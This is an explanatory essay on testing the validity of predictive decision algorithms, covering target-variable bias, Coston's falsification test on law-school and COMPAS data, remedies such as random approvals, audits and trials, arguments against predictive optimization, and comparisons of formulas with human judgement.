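Predictive validity is easy to confuse with accuracy on new data. A developer who checks a cost model against next year's costs tests only its accuracy. Obermeyer and colleagues tested the predictive validity of such a model by comparing the health of Black and White patients with the same score.

A team can ask most of these questions before it trains a model. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) turns them into a list for teams still deciding whether to build one.

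### Five sources of target-variable bias

The validity tests can reveal a gap without explaining it. Guerdan and colleagues use "target-variable bias" for systematic differences between the outcome people care about and the recorded label, and identify five sources:

1. **Outcome measurement error.** The label differs from the target, as when a student fails an exam because of a fever.
2. **Intervention effects.** An earlier decision changed the outcome. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, describe a model that rated patients with asthma as less likely to return to hospital. Their risk was lower because doctors had sent them to intensive care.
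3. **Selective labels.** The outcome exists only for some decisions, as with the loans that banks refuse.
4. **Selection bias.** Earlier decisions depended on facts about people, so some groups are too rare or too common in the data.
5. **Confounding.** Something the model can't see affected both the decision and the outcome. If lecturers gave tutors to the most determined students, tutoring will look more effective than it is.

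Only the first can affect a model whose use doesn't change the outcome, such as one that estimates the calories in a photographed meal. The others arise when decisions change outcomes, as in lending, medicine and hiring.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend several checks. A developer can train a model on one label and test it on others that experts consider reasonable. They can also use a sensitivity analysis to estimate how wrong the label would have to be before a conclusion changed. The check that takes the least effort is the "Oracle Test", in which the developer imagines that a model predicts the label perfectly, then lists the concerns that would remain. For the college's model, those concerns would include the student with the fever.

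### Testing whether a score predicts the wrong thing

Discriminant validity is hard to judge from correlations alone, because some overlap with other constructs is normal. *Falsifying Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a statistical test of whether a score predicts a permitted outcome better than a forbidden one. It resembles a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there shouldn't be one.

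1. The tester chooses one or more permitted outcomes, such as grades, and a forbidden outcome, such as race.
2. Using data from a separate group of people, the tester turns the score s into a probability for each outcome with the curve 1/(1 + e^(As + B)). A and B are fitted separately for each outcome, so that differences in scale don't distort the comparison.
3. For each person in the test data, the tester calculates the error for every outcome. One common measure is log loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the curve gave to what really happened.
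4. With one permitted outcome, the tester checks whether the error for the forbidden outcome is usually larger. With M permitted outcomes, the tester ranks each person's errors from smallest to largest. If the score predicted everything equally well, the forbidden outcome would have an average rank of (M + 2)/2.
5. The score passes if the errors for the forbidden outcome are significantly larger. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, since the sample may have been too small.

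Coston applied this test to a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their admission test scores and college grades. The permitted outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which was predicted worse than all three permitted outcomes for 45.7% of students and better than all three for only 2.4%. It failed for race, which was predicted better than all three for 91% of students.

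The failure for race is hard to interpret because 93% of the people in the data were White, and a very common outcome is easy to predict with a small error. With a worthless score, the prediction would be a 93% chance of being White for everyone, with an average log loss of 0.25. For above-median grades, the prediction would be 50%, with a loss of 0.69. A worthless score would therefore seem to predict race better than grades, by 0.44. Coston reports a difference of 0.50 in a version of the test with one permitted outcome, so this effect could account for most of it. In that version, the model passed for race when Coston left out the second step.

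AUC doesn't depend on how common an outcome is, and it still supports the concern about race. The score's AUC was 0.89 for race, 0.76 for the bar exam, 0.63 for first-year grades and 0.50 for gender. But the dataset was missing some records, particularly of non-white applicants, and students' grades also depend on which school they attended. A fairer test might compare how much the score improves on a constant guess for each outcome.

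Coston also used records from Broward County, Florida, to test whether COMPAS does more than pick out young defendants. COMPAS failed the test, with an AUC of 0.70 for re-arrest and 0.69 for being under 25. But most defendants were 25 or older, so the problem with common outcomes may apply here too. The result for race was borderline, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025 after correcting for two tests.

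The test assumes that re-arrest is an acceptable outcome for the score to predict, so even a clear pass would not have shown that re-arrest is a good measure of crime. The data also left out defendants who stayed in jail, although courts use the score to decide whom to keep there.

### What general remedies can and cannot find

Some remedies address one kind of gap. Examples include choosing a new label for the hospital software, giving less weight to phone behaviour that is easy to change, and stopping a chat assistant's training early. Other remedies are more general, but each has a drawback and misses some problems.

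Comparing **several proxies** for the same thing can show how noisy each one is. If the college uses both an exam and a quiz to measure students' need for help, and the errors in the two are unrelated, it can estimate their reliability from how closely the results agree. It can do this without observing the true need, T, which statisticians call a latent variable. Similar models for categories, such as sick and healthy, assume that the proxies are independent among people in the same true category.

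The extra measurements take time and money, and the method can't detect an error that the proxies share. Suppose both tests contain long word problems, so students with weak English do badly regardless of their mathematics. Let T, the true need, have a variance of 1, the language error 0.5 and each test's own noise 1. The average of ten such tests has a variance of 1 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.6. The college would count the language error as part of T and calculate a reliability of 1.5/1.6 = 0.94, but T accounts for only 1/1.6 = 0.63 of the variance. More tests of the same kind would never raise that share above 1/1.5 = 0.67.

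**Random approvals** address selective labels. A bank could lend $500 each to 400 randomly chosen applicants whom it would normally refuse. If a quarter of them default and pay nothing back, the bank loses $50,000 before counting interest, and it learns the default rate among such applicants to within about 4 percentage points. It still won't learn whether default is the right label, since a borrower who repays by skipping meals counts as a success.

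Random decisions are unacceptable when a mistake could be fatal. A hospital can't withhold antibiotics at random from patients who probably have sepsis, but it can pay specialists to **audit** a random sample of patients with low scores. An audit finds sepsis cases that the score missed, as long as the specialists don't repeat the errors in the label.

**Monitoring after deployment** can detect changes. The Public Safety Assessment, a score for defendants awaiting trial, was built on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. Wang and colleagues report that in some places that used it, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in the training data. Its thresholds led courts there to detain too many people. Comparing predicted and actual rates locally could have exposed this, but someone has to keep collecting outcomes and paying staff to check them. Monitoring also can't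 reveal a gap that was present from the start and never changes. The hospital software could have predicted costs equally well every year while underrating the needs of Black patients.

**A randomised trial of the decision** compares what happens to people when staff have the score and when they don't. Two trials in American child protection had encouraging results. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) randomised whether workers had access to an algorithm when deciding whom to investigate, across 4,681 cases. With the algorithm, hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%, and Black children came under less surveillance. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo) found that, across 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, access to a risk score led to more services and foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and to fewer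 later reports of maltreatment.

Injury admissions are a better measure of harm than reports, because child-protection workers don't decide which injured children a hospital admits. Reports could fall partly because a child in foster care sees different adults.

An accurate score doesn't guarantee better decisions. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael and Greiner (2024) ran an experiment with a score for defendants awaiting trial and found that it did not make a judge's cash bail decisions more accurate. Decisions based on the score alone would have been worse than the judge's.

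Trials are slow and often need many people. By the usual statistical standards, researchers need about 5,300 people in each group to detect a fall in the rate of a bad outcome from 4% to 3%. A trial also misses harms that nobody records, and it may end before people learn to game the score.

### The case against automating these decisions

Wang and colleagues think tests come too late for many systems. They use "predictive optimization" to mean using machine learning to predict a person's future and basing an organisation's decision about that person on the prediction. They collected 47 examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and examined eight closely, including COMPAS and Optum's Impact Pro.

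Wang and colleagues found evidence of the same seven problems in all eight systems. Four appear in the cases above: poor labels, changed conditions, gaming, and predictions that don't show which action would help. The other three are that people's lives are hard to predict, that errors fall unequally on different groups, and that people can't effectively challenge a decision. Wang and colleagues argue that these problems come from the method itself, so new systems will probably have them too. The remedies also remove much of the method's advantage. A proper appeals process, for example, needs staff to explain decisions and correct records, which uses up the savings from automation.

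They illustrate this with an invented American state that replaces its minimum driving age with a prediction of each applicant's accident risk. Accidents fall at first, but families move to richer neighbourhoods to improve their children's scores, parents can't plan when to buy a car, and teenagers who fail never learn why.

Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that developers should have to justify them before use. The abstract of their 2024 version drops this phrase and argues that the method fails by its own standards. Neither version calls for a ban. The 2023 draft requires stronger justification when the state decides, when people have no alternative, and when the decision imposes a burden such as jail, while an advertisement for holidays needs little.

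They suggest replacing some predictions with simple published rules or partial lotteries. The college could set a short mathematics test in September and draw lots among the students who fail it. Hiring another tutor might also do more good than improving the college's model. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) develops a theory for comparing those two options.

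The evidence for the presumption is uneven. Wang and colleagues chose the eight cases partly for their serious consequences, and their evidence of all seven problems in a life insurance score is only partial or circumstantial. One of the eight cases was a child-protection score from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The two trials in child protection suggest that developers can sometimes meet the burden of proof, although people still made the decisions in those trials.

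### How human judgement compares

Judges and doctors without software also rely on proxies, such as a defendant's manner in court. The psychologist Paul Meehl compared expert judgement with statistical rules in 1954, and *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reviews the evidence since the 1920s. In an early study of parole in Illinois, the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 favourable factors each prisoner had. Predictions based on this count were correct for 86% of the men expected to succeed and 51% of those expected to fail. The corresponding figures were 85% and 30% for one prison psychiatrist and 80% and 51% for another, though the psychiatrists left some cases undecided.

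Later reviews found the same pattern. In one, covering 136 comparisons, formulas were clearly better in 46%, about equal in 48% and clearly worse in less than 6%. In another, of 48 comparisons, the figures were 52%, 38% and 10%.

Recht accepts this evidence but argues that the scoring method almost guarantees it. Suppose a share q of the people with a certain record reoffend, and a forecaster gives each of them a probability p. The average squared error is

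q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is smallest when p = q. The best forecast is therefore the group's actual rate, and past records are a good guide to that rate if the future resembles the past. An expert can win only by knowing something that the record omits. In Meehl's example, a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but has just broken a leg. Experts could in principle notice many such exceptions, yet in these studies they rarely gained enough from them to beat the formula.

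Studies comparing people with formulas also score both against the recorded outcome, so a parole officer gets no credit for considering how prison would affect a man's children. The studies are good evidence that formulas forecast labels well when there are only a few possible outcomes, but they can't show whether people or formulas better judge what the labels stand for.

In criminal justice, algorithms have shown much larger gains in simulations than in actual courts. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) describe a study of bail in New York City, where judges jailed about 10% of defendants with almost no predicted risk. They also released nearly half of one group of defendants who had about an 80% chance of missing court or being arrested again. In a simulation, an algorithm could cut detentions by up to 40% without more missed court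 dates or rearrests. Ludwig and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, that judges may have aims the data omit, and that a simulation can't show how judges will respond to a score. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and machine*, reviews the research and concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial release and sentencing decisions.

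Staff can also correct a faulty score. Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) studied a child-welfare tool that sometimes displayed the wrong score because of a technical fault. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong. Their decisions also had much smaller racial and economic disparities than the algorithm alone would have produced. In the care management programme, by contrast, doctors corrected little of the racial gap, so an organisation has to measure how its own staff use a score.

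Human judgement therefore needs testing too. An employer that drops its software and returns to unstructured interviews has swapped one untested proxy for another. But a formula's better forecasts don't resolve the problem with appeals that Wang and colleagues raise. They cite the Dutch welfare scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused 30,000 parents of fraud, often because of incorrect data that the parents could not challenge.

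### The objection that every check is another proxy

Chronic conditions are a proxy for health, and supervisors' ratings are a proxy for good work. If every check relies on a proxy, testing may seem never to get closer to the target.

A check on a score can be imperfect, as long as its errors have different causes from the score's errors. This is why blood tests for diabetes are a useful check on doctors' diagnoses.

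Some tests of a score don't require measuring the target. A tester can change something that couldn't affect the target, such as by adding a bookshelf to the background of an applicant's video, and check whether the score changes. Tests like this can show that a score is faulty, but not that it is valid.

The objection is strongest when people disagree about the target itself. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of the dispute over whether COMPAS was fair. Journalists found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than White defendants. Its maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups.

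A score can be equally accurate about the people it flags in two groups and still have a higher rate of false alarms in one of them. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group are later re-arrested, and 20 of 100 in another. A score flags 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second, and 60% of those flagged in each group are re-arrested. It has then wrongly flagged 20 of the 50 people in the first group who were not re-arrested (40%), but only 8 of the 80 in the second (10%). More data would make these figures more precise, but a court would still have to decide whether it wants equal accuracy among the people flagged or equal false alarm rates among those not re-arrested.
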